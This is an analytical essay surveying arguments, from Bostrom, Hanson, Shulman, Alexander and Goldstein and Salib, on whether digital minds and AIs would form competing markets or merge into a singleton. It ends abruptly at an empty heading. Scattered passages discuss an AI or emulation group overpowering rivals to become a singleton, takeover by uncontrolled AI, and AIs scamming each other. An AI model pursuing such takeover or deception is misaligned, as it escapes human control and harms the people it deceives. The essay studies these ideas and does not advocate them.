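| Property rights | Two people cannot both use the same good, so something must decide who gets it | It assigns every resource to its best use |

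The claim about currency is the least convincing of the four. Economists usually explain money as a way to avoid barter, in which a baker who wants shoes must find a shoemaker who wants bread. People would face this problem even if they knew each other's preferences perfectly. The limit behind property rights applies to AIs as well as humans, because no AI can use the same kilowatt-hour in two machines. Still, a unified AI could choose between the machines without deciding which of them owned the electricity, as a family can share an oven without dividing up its ownership. The claim about prices is harder to judge, because it depends on whether a planner that could see everything could also work out the best use of resources without prices.

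The essay makes a good case that one agent would not need money or contracts among its own parts. But it also asks why AIs would "remain separate enough to need trade", and they might do so simply because they work for different principals. If the drug AI copied the shipping AI's weights, it could schedule ships, but it would not start working for the shipping company's profits. The essay observes that the leading models from OpenAI, DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic are the best at virtually all the tasks AI can do. Those companies still compete for customers despite this similarity.

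To end that separation, the AIs would have to merge their goals, and rivals would have to trust each other first. One commenter asked how AIs would verify each other's commitments, since an AI that learned to scam others would do so. The essay has no answer to this, but Dai's proposal to verify a jointly built AI is an attempt at one.

### The dispute over context

The longest exchange under the essay was about context, meaning the instructions, documents and past experience that an AI needs for a particular job. The commenter chasmani argued that even a very powerful AI needs the right context, and that supplying it turns a general AI into a specialized one. Because resources are limited, chasmani said, different problems will require different contexts, so there would be many specialized intelligences instead of one universal one, even if they all had the same weights.

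The author replied that people differ so much because each has a lifetime of experience that they can barely share with others. Instances of an AI model such as Claude could merge and share their contexts far faster and more accurately than people can share their experience.

Other commenters doubted that this would be so easy. An AI can copy another's context, but the accumulated text eventually exceeds what a model can take in at once. If the experience is stored in the weights instead, the model may forget things it learned earlier. One commenter added that if every instance kept updating its own weights, the instances might become too different to exchange individual skills. The only solution might then be to copy the whole AI that had learned something important.

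The author answered that instances could share summaries. Most experience can be greatly compressed, although a random password cannot. The context for a typical job is also probably small, mostly who the clients and colleagues are and what they want. People become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and they spend part of that time learning general professional skills that an AI would already have. Patel suggests in a footnote that a narrow channel between copies might even be useful, because it would force them to pick out what matters.

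The author's main opponent accepted that one model might learn any single job quickly, but doubted that it could know every job at once. The opponent thought the crucial question was whether the number of important new contexts would grow at least as fast as a model's capacity to learn them, and guessed that it would. This is plausible, since better AIs would also start more projects and so create more for a central mind to learn. The author countered that actual jobs may involve far fewer contexts than are possible in theory. Neither side gave figures for either rate.

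The author then distinguished two kinds of context. One is the instruction to do job A or job B, which any worker needs. The other is the experience each job requires, and the author thought one machine could hold the experience for both jobs and switch between them. The commenter replied with a third kind, information that other instances don't have by default, such as a company's internal documents, an instance's own chain of thought, and users' private instructions or preferences. The commenter thought this might bring back the world of many separate agents that the essay had rejected. The author did not answer.

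In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, an interview with economics podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin, Krier said that much local knowledge is never written down and doubted that one giant model could guess all of it. He expects a layer of software close to each business to fit AI to local needs, often with smaller and cheaper models. He was "definitely not sure" about this, and he noted that Walmart gains a lot from its size.

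Differences in knowledge lead to a division of labor but not, by themselves, to a market. Walmart's store managers know things that headquarters doesn't, and the company handles this through reports and delegation. The third kind of context is a stronger objection because owners often keep it secret. Two hospital chains might use copies of the same model and still refuse to share their research or the prices they pay for drugs. If one owner bought both chains, it could let the copies share all of this. While the chains remain rivals, better ways of sharing context will not make them share it.

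## The case for a singleton as a restraint on competition

If no one has authority over rival owners, their competition could do something worse than keep useful knowledge apart. It could gradually eliminate whatever people value that does not help anyone win. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gives this as a reason to want a singleton. He does not object to markets as such, and his singleton could leave most trade alone while changing what the competition rewards.

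### How competition could remove what people value

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has led from simple replicators to conscious beings with culture. He replies that the past is a biased sample. Even if life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, all observers would live on the others and look back on a long record of progress.

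Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and competition, and Bostrom expects all three among digital minds. The minds would vary because some people would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure, and because learning and upgrades would keep producing new types. A copy would inherit the original's preferences and could start work at once. They would compete for resources because a population that can double in days soon outgrows any economy and drives wages toward subsistence.

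Much of what makes life worthwhile takes time and resources. Bostrom's examples include humor, love, games, art, dancing and friendship. A taste for them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it might not help anyone in a digital economy. The fittest worker might do nothing but drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

In a worse scenario, the workers are not conscious. An emulation might rent an arithmetic module instead of doing its own sums, then a language module, and finally a module that manages its personal life. Emulations that kept doing these things themselves would lose out to more efficient ones. Eventually the economy might consist of modules that produce great wealth with no one conscious to enjoy it. This could happen only if human-like minds are not the most efficient way to group abilities, which Bostrom considers possible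 but unproven.

He also considers whether showing off might preserve some of these activities. A peacock's tail signals health because only a healthy bird can grow one, and art or wit might similarly signal the quality of a mind. But many such displays exist to attract mates, and digital minds could reproduce without mating. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly instead of relying on its displays.

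Even a modest cost adds up quickly. In a hypothetical example, two lineages of AIs start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 2 percent a year, while the other spends part of its income on leisure and grows by 1 percent.

| | Start | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wealth of the faster lineage** | 1 | 7.2 | about 20,000 |
| **Wealth of the slower lineage** | 1 | 2.7 | 145 |
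| **Slower lineage's share of the total** | 50% | 27% | 0.7% |

After 500 years, the slower lineage is 145 times richer than it was at the start but owns less than 1 percent of the total. Bostrom distinguishes this defeat from extinction, which could follow if resources ran out and the faster lineage took the slower one's holdings. He considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because resources that could have supported worthwhile lives go to something else. His view depends on judging the future by how much good it contains, since by the Pareto standard the slower lineage has lost nothing.

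### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could stop it

One remedy would be to prevent minds that care only about growth from arising. Error-correcting codes could stop accidental changes when minds are copied, but learning and upgrades could still change them unless society banned experiments altogether. Even a ban would not be enough, because some people already care only about growth.

Bostrom therefore prefers to change the incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that live fuller lives. In the example, if the two lineages start with equal wealth, moving half a percent of the faster one's wealth to the slower one each year would make both grow by 1.5 percent, so each would keep half of the total.

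Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value such lives could pay for them without a tax. The more productive minds might rob the others, or get laws passed in their own favor. People's values could drift over the generations. And even if a million people all wanted worthwhile lives to exist in the distant future, each would know that one contribution makes almost no difference, so too few would contribute.

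But a single country could not solve the problem for long. Suppose the country with the tax grows by 1.5 percent a year, while a rival that starts at the same size contains only the faster type and grows by 2 percent. After 500 years, the country with the tax has about 8 percent of their combined wealth, because selection now works on countries instead of lineages. The country might also foresee this and drop the tax long before it fell behind. Only a power with no outside competitors could keep the tax forever.

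Bostrom sees no strong reason for or against assuming that competition will go this way. He concludes that if it does so by default, only a singleton can prevent it.

### What a singleton could solve, and what it could cost

*What is a Singleton?* lists harmful selection as one of four coordination problems that may have no solution in a world of many independent powers. Another is arms races, which are expensive even if nobody goes to war. A third is a race to colonize space that wastes its resources. The fourth is extreme inequality, which could arise if one state or group gained a decisive technological lead and used it against everyone else. Bostrom's point is that a singleton created before anyone gained such a lead could share the benefits more fairly than the winner, which might itself become a singleton.

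The main drawback he admits is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilization. When one state among many adopts a disastrous economic system, others can overtake it or intervene. Its people can emigrate, new technology can reach it from abroad, and its reformers can learn from more successful countries. East Germans could compare their lives with those of West Germans, and until 1961 many left through Berlin. A bad singleton would have no rival to overtake it, and its people would have nowhere to flee and no outside example to learn from.

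A good singleton could reduce this danger by preserving a variety of societies within itself, but a bad one would have little reason to. Some kinds of singleton would also add costly layers of bureaucracy, and trying to create one by force could start a war. If a singleton were stable enough to resist selection forever, a tyrannical one could last just as long. Bostrom acknowledges this risk and says that whether to promote a singleton now is a separate question.

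### Alexander's Moloch

The best-known popular statement of the case is Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, from July 2014. Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, stands for competition in which everyone gives up something valuable to get ahead, but nobody gets ahead because everyone else does the same. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi counts fourteen such traps in Alexander's essay. In one, fishermen would all benefit from using filters, but they cannot punish those who don't.

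Suppose there are 100 fishermen, and each filter costs its owner $30 a month and adds $1 a month to everyone's catch. If they all use a filter, each gains $70 a month. But any one of them can save $30 and lose only $1 by removing his own. If they all do this, none of them gains anything.

A local authority could fix this by fining anyone without a filter. But Alexander wants a superintelligence that rules the entire universe as a "Gardener" and optimizes for human values, because an authority over anything smaller would still have competitors.

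*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* responds that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100 percent selfish, when being 95 percent selfish would be more or less enough to change the outcome. Whether it would be enough depends on what the filter costs. A fisherman who values a dollar for someone else at 5 cents for himself would value his own filter at about $6, so he would keep it if it cost $5 but not if it cost $30. Competition can also select against generosity that costs something and earns nothing in return, just as it can against leisure.

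A better reply is that harsh competition produced human kindness. According to *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a group that cooperates can defeat individuals who fight alone, so selection favored affection and the anger that makes people punish cheats. Competition also doesn't always end with a single type. Plankton compete fiercely in a largely uniform ocean, yet they remain diverse. When one species becomes common, others gain by specializing in countering it.

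Cooperation of this kind depends on roughly equal power, repeated dealings and memory of who cheated. People also cannot work out exactly when cheating would benefit them, so they adopt simple rules such as not stealing. Superintelligent AIs might be able to work this out, and some might be too powerful to fear punishment. This reply therefore gives good reason to expect cooperation among equals to survive, but much less reason to expect kindness to the weak, or leisure that doesn't make anyone more productive.

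Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, argues that Alexander's essay does not adequately distinguish two problems. The first is that of the fishermen, who all want clean water and would all benefit from an enforceable agreement. The second would arise if some agents valued growth for its own sake, because an agreement to grow more slowly would deprive them of the only thing they want. Carlsmith calls such agents "locusts", although he came to regret the word.

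The two lineages could face either problem. If the faster one also likes leisure, and works only for fear of falling behind, both would gain from agreeing to take time off. If it wants nothing but growth, somebody would have to restrain it against its will. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a lot of this restraint, and he finds this frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they could not overthrow him. In Bostrom's darker scenario, unrestrained competition eliminates consciousness. Carlsmith is less sure that it would, because any sufficiently intelligent, self-reflective agent might be conscious.

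### Restraint without a single authority

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi examines how likely an "evolutionary future" is, meaning one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. According to Assadi, world government is only one of three conditions that could prevent such a future, along with strong coordination among separate powers and a strong advantage for defense over attack.

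The rise of farming is a historical example. Early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer or a farmer's subject, though probably few would have chosen this for humanity.

Groups can coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licenses and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved over by one each day, and did the monitoring and enforcement themselves. Countries have also coordinated globally to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

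Rival powers would find it harder to agree to limit their own growth or weapons, because each would need proof that the others were complying. Such proof can be hard to get. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which contestants had to write software for checking nuclear disarmament that looked honest to expert reviewers but secretly allowed cheating. The winning program could mistake an object with very little fissile material for a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

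Even if rival powers solved this problem, the result might not be a real alternative to a singleton. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as one possible singleton. An agreement that could restrain every power forever would be very close to such an alliance, and Assadi accepts that the line between world government and strong coordination may be fuzzy.

A defensive advantage, by contrast, would let many independent powers ignore their competitors. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them before ocean navigation improved. A country whose borders nobody could breach could likewise tax growth and subsidize leisure for as long as it liked. Its share of the world's wealth would still shrink, but it could keep what it had. Nobody knows whether future technology will favor defense, though one commenter on Carlsmith's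 talk put the chance that it will in space at perhaps 80 percent.

Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound. If competition is certain to prevail when none of them holds, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Assadi recommends no particular figures. Someone who put these probabilities at 70, 60 and 50 percent would get a bound of 21 percent. To get a bound below 1 percent, they would need to be about 80 percent confident that each safeguard would work if the earlier ones failed. The calculation sets aside extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI. It also depends heavily on assuming that competition is certain to prevail without a safeguard, and competition would need enough time and access to resources to do so.

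### How much time and open access selection needs

In the example, the slower lineage falls below 1 percent of the total after about 470 years, so the argument does not require unlimited time. The less leisure slows growth, the longer this takes. If leisure reduced growth by only a hundredth of a percentage point, from 2 percent to 1.99, the same decline would take about 47,000 years. The process could be much faster among digital minds, since they could reproduce in days.

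Competition eliminates a trait only if it remains a disadvantage throughout. Assadi argues that technology now changes too quickly for competition to settle which institutions work best at any one level of technology. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer and the restrictions probably make them less competitive. Selection could become stronger again if technological progress slows. Rapid change protects particular laws and customs more than it protects leisure, because reinvesting more of one's income is an advantage at almost any level of technology.

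Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* sets out similar requirements for applying evolutionary theory to space colonists a million years from now. The colonists must vary in their goals and strategies and be free of central control, innovation must have slowed, and the competition must last long enough. Hanson gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. This is much weaker than a forecast that everything people value will disappear, and he thinks even these colonists could find happiness in their hard lives.

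It also matters whether the competition ever ends. If it never does, a lineage that values leisure can never safely stop working. But in a long, finite contest, a patient lineage could reinvest everything for 500 years, keep pace with its rival, and start enjoying itself once it was safe, so such a contest threatens patient minds less than minds that want leisure now. Carlsmith uses the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that good agents can always copy a winning strategy in this way, and he doubts that it holds in general.

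A few minds devoted to growth could come to own most wealth even if no new kinds of mind appeared, so open entry matters less than it may seem. If they start with a thousandth of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 2 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 1 percent, they will own more than half after about 700 years.

These minds need access to resources. If every power plant has an owner and property is secure, they can buy plants or build better ones, but they cannot take one from an owner who refuses to sell. The argument for a singleton is therefore strongest where property rights are weak or, as in most of space, do not yet exist.

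## An economy of competing brain emulations

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed description so far of a market order among digital minds. Hanson had derived its central result much earlier, in the magazine article *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). In both works, emulations of human brains, which Hanson calls ems, do most of the economy's work. They compete for jobs, and no single power rules them. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* counts the book among the few treatments of a world with very many competing AIs.

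Hanson starts from a few assumptions and applies standard economics, physics and computer science. He assumes that brain emulations arrive before any other human-level AI. He also assumes that other AI is less than halfway to human abilities when the first emulations appear, so employers still badly need human-like minds.

He also assumes that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it. They would learn how small units such as brain cells respond to signals, scan one person's brain to record every unit and connection, and run the resulting model on a computer. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. The em would act like the person it came from. Engineers could copy it or change its speed, but they could make only limited tweaks to its design.

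Finally, Hanson assumes that markets are competitive, regulation is light, and property and contracts hold. He chose some of his assumptions because he thought them likely and others because they keep the analysis simple. The book is therefore a conditional forecast, and he accepts that strong global limits on copying would prevent much of what it describes.

### Why wages fall to the cost of hardware

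Suppose a brain emulation can earn $10 an hour, and the computer it runs on costs $1 an hour, including energy and cooling. Anyone who pays for another copy gains $9 an hour, so people make more copies. Each new worker pushes the wage down a little, and copying stops being profitable only when the wage reaches $1. If computers are scarce at first, their owners can charge more than $1 and take much of the gain. Factories then build more computers until the rent falls to the cost of supplying them.

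The em has to agree to this, at least in Hanson's 1994 version. In his example, a contract lawyer lets someone copy her if she expects the copy to earn enough to find its life worth living. The copy needs no savings, because a lender can buy its hardware and collect repayments from its wages. Most lawyers might refuse to live on $1 an hour, but copies of one who accepts can fill every vacancy in the profession. Wages fall this low only if at least a few lawyers accept, since a single family of copies could limit its own numbers and hold out for more. In the book, Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the hardware cost, or at most about $4 an hour in the lawyer example.

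A standard formula, with figures that are not Hanson's, shows how income is divided as the number of workers grows. Let output be proportional to *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3, where *L* is the number of workers and *K* stands for land, machines and everything else they use. Workers then receive 70 percent of income. If *K* stays fixed, the wage falls from $10 to $1 when there are about 2,150 times as many workers. Output, total wages and the income of those who own the land and machines are then all about 215 times larger.

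The workers, however, pay nearly all of their 70 percent to whoever owns the computers they run on, so almost all income ends up with the owners of hardware, land and other capital. Bostrom reaches the same conclusion in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 17* summarizes. Humans can no longer live by working, since an employer can get the same work for $1 an hour. Hanson expects them to live comfortably on their investments, if they have some and can keep them. In 1994 he advised readers to swap part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds.

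Low wages need not mean misery. Ems would feel no hunger or sickness and could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings, though they might work 12 hours of each day as they experience it. Slavery would bring little profit, because an owner who took an em's $1 wage would still have to pay $1 for its hardware. Hanson adds that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. Econlib's review *The Age of Em* (2016) quotes this passage as an example of how Hanson's attempts to calm readers backfire. The complaint is fair, since a condition can be both normal and bad. Hanson's better defense is that ems would choose to make copies on these terms, and that a new copy would share the judgment of the em that chose to make it.

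Bostrom points out that some ems could stay rich. A clan that copies itself without limit becomes poor, while one that adds members more slowly than its capital grows becomes richer per head. If property is secure, the slower-growing clan keeps its wealth. But if a government taxes that clan to give every new copy an income, the population grows until everyone is poor.

A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 18*, the next guide in the series, proposed a way around this. The law would treat each lineage as one citizen, with one basic income and a fixed number of votes, however many copies it contained. Another reader objected that only a monopoly on power could enforce such a law, which would mean a singleton. A single country could probably enforce it at home, but it would face the same foreign competition as the country Bostrom describes that taxes growth.

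### Growth, speed and cities

Copying also changes how fast the economy can grow. Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) explains this by comparing the em era with earlier ones.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Main limit on growth |
|---|---|---|
| **Foraging** | About 250,000 years | Finding new sources of food |
| **Farming** | About 1,000 years | Good land |
| **Industry** | About 15 years | Skilled workers |
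| **Ems** | A month or less | Eventually, raw materials and space on Earth |

Today factories can make machines much faster than people can raise and train workers to use them. In the formula above, doubling everything except the workers raises output by only 23 percent, while doubling everything including the workers doubles output. If factories could make ems as quickly as they make machines, and land remained plentiful, the economy could double as fast as the factories could reproduce themselves.

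Hanson's estimate that the em economy would double every few weeks comes partly from how long today's factories take to produce their own mass and partly from the historical trend. The trend is weak evidence because it rests on only three eras. The factory estimate is better, but mines and power stations would have to keep pace, and the slowest essential industry could hold back the rest. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, puts the em economy at thousands to perhaps billions of times the size of the human one within two years. Doubling once a month for two years would multiply it by about 17 million.

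To most ems, an economy that doubled every month would seem to grow slowly. An em's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, and Hanson expects a typical em to run at 1,000 times human speed. A month would then feel like 83 years, and the economy would seem to grow by about 0.8 percent a year, which is slower than most rich countries grow now. The em era might last only a year or two by the calendar before something replaced it, but a typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years.

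Fast minds have to live close together because signals take time to travel. Ems at 1,000 times human speed could meet naturally in virtual reality only within about 15 kilometers of each other. Cities also make people more productive. According to *Brain emulation economies*, doubling a city's population today raises output per person by about 10 percent, but congestion costs per person by 34 percent. Ems could avoid most of this congestion by meeting virtually. Hanson therefore expects most of them to live in a few huge, dense cities, or perhaps only one, with cooling pipes filling about half the volume.

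### Prices, clans and firms

Investors in this economy use wages to decide which ems to copy. If accountants start to earn more than their hardware costs, someone can make more accountants, who are ready to work at once. Hardware rents also limit how fast ems run. An em that runs eight times faster costs about eight times as much, so an employer will pay for the speed only when a deadline or difficult coordination makes it worthwhile.

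City space is harder to sell because the value of a site depends on who gets the neighboring ones. A company might value two adjoining floors at $10 million together and either one alone at nothing. If it bids for them separately, it may pay for a floor it cannot use. Hanson suggests combinatorial auctions, in which the company can bid $10 million for the pair and nothing for each floor alone. He thinks such auctions could replace central zoning and avoid much of its lobbying. He also proposes decision markets, in which speculators bet on the results of different policies so that a government can choose the one with the best forecast. Em cities would still have governments that make plans, but those governments would use prices to decide.

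Emulations would do much of their coordination without prices. All the copies of one original human form a clan, and Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most wages. Each clan would go by one name, such as John, and might have billions of members, who would trust each other more than identical twins do now. A clan could borrow money, accept legal liability, negotiate wages and buy goods for all its members.

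Firms would still organize most production, because a job usually needs more than one kind of person. They would hire from several clans and often copy whole teams that worked well together. Clans could build trust by putting their reputations behind their members and buying shares in the firms. They could also cause trouble, for instance if a manager promoted his own copies, so firms would need strict rules against nepotism. In Coase's terms, clan loyalty would lower the cost of organizing work inside a firm only if the clan's interests matched the firm's. Hanson expects firms to be larger than today's, with bigger market shares and lower markups.

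Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs, would do most of the work. An em might make a spur at the start of the workday, then end it or retire it to a very slow speed when its task was done. Many tasks would take about an hour of the spur's subjective time. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, although an em would lose whatever an ended spur had learned. He expects ems to think of ending a spur as forgetting rather than dying. In 1994 he compared it to being too drunk to remember a party.

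Spurs could also save some deals that would otherwise fail because one side has a secret. Two negotiators could each put a spur into a sealed computer, where one spur would explain the secret to the other. The computer would release only a yes or no, so a buyer could learn that an invention works without learning how. This weakens Dai's argument that AIs should merge to avoid missing such deals, although a seller could still hold out for a higher price.

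### From clans to superorganisms

Hanson's clans are families of individuals who still care about their own lives. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favor more unified groups he called superorganisms, made up of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

A superorganism would have several advantages at work because its members would accept deletion, which self-concerned ems would try to avoid. To avoid the output people lose to sleep, tiredness and boredom, it could save a member at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy from that state for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The superorganism could also teach a million copies of one member in different ways,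 keep the most successful as the model for the next generation, and delete the rest.

Willing members might not be hard to find. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if their body is destroyed and rebuilt exactly somewhere else. Even an em that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about each other, because if it makes two and values them equally, it does best when neither puts itself first.

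In a subsistence economy, a small advantage can be decisive. If an ordinary em produces $1 worth of work an hour and a member of a superorganism produces $1.05, the superorganism can bid up to $1.05 an hour for hardware. Ordinary ems that live on their wages cannot pay once the rent rises above $1. Ems that earned several times the hardware cost, as Hanson's estimate allows, could survive this small advantage by spending less on other things, but that would not save them from a severalfold advantage.

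A country could protect its ordinary ems by banning superorganisms, but it might quickly fall behind. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the one with the ban doubles every four weeks while the one that allows superorganisms doubles every three. After a year, the second is 20 times larger. Shulman adds that deterrence might also fail. He imagines a surprise attack that would completely destroy a rival but provoke retaliation that killed 90 percent of the attacker's population. Self-concerned ems would each face a 90 percent chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies, using the defeated country's resources to build the hardware.

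In this way, a market could turn into a few unified actors and then into one. Shulman also describes a peaceful route, in which superorganisms agree to enforce a treaty together. Each would contribute copies of a trusted member to joint inspection teams, which would run inside a program that every side could examine. Inspectors could send out only short, public messages, and regularly restoring them to an earlier saved state would make them forget any secrets they had seen. A country could therefore let them in without helping its rivals. With enough teams, the treaty would amount to a singleton. Shulman thinks superorganisms would want one, because otherwise competition could force them all to adopt risky changes to their minds.

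### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that both evolution and human organizations enforce shared values much more strongly on a small scale than on a large one. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a species do, and a team agrees more than a nation. He suspects this is because shared values take a lot of effort to maintain. As the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, and someone has to detect and correct the differences. Even agents with the same values can coordinate badly.

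Shulman's remedy for changing values is to replace each copy before it has time to change. Hanson replied that this would also discard what the copies learn. If one copy spends 20 years designing bridges while another spends 20 years in court, there may be no way to combine their experience in one mind, and a copy that is fairly good at both jobs would lose to a specialist in each. Bostrom's partial answer is that a superorganism could train one branch of a lineage as accountants and another as engineers, and then make many copies of each. This would give it a range of skills, but not the range of talents it could get from a thousand different originals.

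Hanson's other main objection was that ordinary contracts could provide most of the same gains. An em could agree, before making a copy, that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Em society would need property rights in any case to stop clans from stealing from or enslaving each other's members, and applying the same rights within a clan would cost little more. He concluded that Shulman had shown at most that organizations might become somewhat larger, not that one would include the whole world.

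This reply is strong for production. A firm that can end a copy under a contract gets much of the benefit of a copy that ends itself willingly, though it may have to force some copies to keep the agreement. The reply is weaker for relations between states, because no court has authority over them and a contract cannot restore deterrence. Hanson's own forecast adds to this difficulty. He expects a few giant city-states, and a world with three or four such powers is closer to a singleton than today's world of 193 countries. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems, because a ruler could run faster than everyone else and put his own spurs in trusted positions.

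### Bostrom's three routes to a singleton

Bostrom's chapter discusses superorganisms as one of three ways a world of many powers could later become a singleton. He notes that they would gain the most where the law protects ems from being deleted without their consent. Other employers would then have to support obsolete workers forever, while a superorganism's workers would volunteer for deletion.

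A singleton could also emerge through a second technological leap, if ems eventually invent a self-improving AI and the first group to do so overpowers the rest. Such a breakthrough could take only days or hours for minds that think thousands of times faster than humans, so even a lead of a few days might be enough. Bostrom adds that the lead would matter less if spying and imitation sped up just as much. Hanson expects the em economy to double many times before human-level AI software appears. He thinks it quite unlikely that such software would then improve explosively in one small place and take over the world.

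The third route is a treaty to avoid wars and arms races. Even with perfect lie detectors, an official could order subordinates to cheat and to hide it from everyone, including him, then erase his memory of the order and pass every test. A force strong enough to police the most powerful states could enforce the treaty, but Bostrom points out that it would in effect be a singleton. Its designers might already be superintelligent, which would improve their chances of building one that served everyone who had a say in it.

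### AI that is not a copied brain

Hanson expected brain emulation to arrive before advanced AI, which now looks wrong. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI models trained on data already do a great deal of skilled work. Some of his argument also applies to these models. Any software is cheap to copy, so if several developers offer models that can do the same job, competition should push the price of that job toward the cost of running them. Economic growth could also speed up for the reason Hanson gives, once machines can do both physical and office work.

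An em earns a wage and pays its rent from it, but today's models own nothing, so their developers and customers keep whatever is left after the hardware costs. Hanson anticipated part of this in 1994, when he wrote that trained labor might sell like software, well above the cost of one more copy, so that sellers could recover their training costs. With only a few developers, the price could stay above the hardware cost for a long time.

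Clans are a poorer guide. Copies of one AI model are at least as similar to each other as members of a clan, but they work for thousands of different customers and do not pool their money or bargain together. The limit on redesigning minds is also gone, since AI developers routinely retrain and alter their models. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era he was forecasting would end once people could substantially modify minds or merge copies, and that many of his conclusions might then no longer apply.

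Shulman's argument may carry over better. The abstract of his seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010) applies it to any intelligent software that people can copy cheaply. Bostrom likewise holds that commitment to a common goal makes a group a superorganism, whether or not its members are copies of one original. Developers can already shut down a copy of a model after each task without persuading it to accept deletion. Commitment to a common goal is harder to produce, as it is for the loyal copies in Dai's argument.

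Beren (2026), in a self-described "wildly speculative" blog post, argues that easier communication and coordination could let AIs form a "supermind," perhaps eventually a singleton. Easier communication would answer some of Hanson's objections, particularly if specialized copies could share what they had learned, but it would not by itself keep the copies' values the same.

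## The case for markets under a common government

Hanson assumed light regulation, so government has a small role in his forecast. Goldstein and Salib give it a much larger role in *Liberalism Forever*, where they argue that democratically governed markets are the best system even for a future with superintelligent AI and colonies around other stars. Trade would allocate most resources, while elected governments would break up monopolies, pay for research and support people whose work nobody wants to buy.

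The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are responding to longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future and often fear that a small mistake now could ruin it. Goldstein and Salib think the longtermist literature risks repeating Karl Marx's error. Marx saw that early industry pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, and he predicted a crisis. He did not foresee how far wages would rise, or that voters would create the welfare state. The comparison is encouraging, but it is a single case in which employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers, and AI could remove both needs.

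### Old arguments under new conditions

Goldstein and Salib examine each standard argument for markets and democracy and ask whether advanced AI, explosive industrial growth or space settlement would make one of its assumptions false.

Their case for markets relies on two theorems. One, from the first section, is that competitive markets reach a Pareto efficient allocation under certain conditions. The other is that a market can reach any efficient allocation if a government first redistributes wealth in the right way. Therefore, even a perfect planner that knew what everyone wants could not improve on a perfect market with the right redistribution, and they doubt that a planner could learn this. But the second theorem gives no reason to expect that a government will redistribute well, and neither theorem applies where markets fail.

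One such failure is monopoly. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought worry in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that whoever reaches other stars first might keep the resources there. Goldstein and Salib reply that Rockefeller and Carnegie also had enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners tend to sell resources to people who can make better use of them, and an owner who holds out for more encourages others to invent substitutes. Goldstein and Salib would therefore divide space into clear, medium-sized, privately owned parcels, even if the first arrivals get them. In an interview with Forethought, they added that nobody is likely to monopolize energy in space, because newcomers could always add to the supply.

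These replies assume conditions that may not last. Standard Oil lost its position partly because the US Supreme Court upheld its breakup in 1911. An order to break up a company 50 light-years away would take 50 years to arrive. Energy, unlike steel, has no substitutes, and newcomers cannot add to the supply once every star within reach has an owner.

Markets also fail when a deal harms or benefits outsiders, an effect economists call an externality. Goldstein and Salib argue that most harmful externalities are local, like the risk of a car crash, so they need not get worse as civilization grows. They argue that the externalities that reach everyone are mostly good, such as scientific discoveries, which any number of people can use. If a discovery costs $1 billion, 8 billion people can pay for it with 12.5 cents each, and a trillion people with a tenth of a cent each. This seems too optimistic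 about harm. Their own paper cites Bostrom's hypothesis that technology may put very destructive weapons within ordinary people's reach, and an engineered disease would not stay local.

They also hope that longer lives will reduce short-sightedness. People today invest too little in benefits that will arrive after their deaths, but someone who expects to live for 10,000 years has selfish reasons to prevent a disaster 1,000 years from now. Such a person might still neglect the unborn by investing only in private goods, but she would have some reason to support research because she would live to enjoy the growth it produced.

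### What elections add

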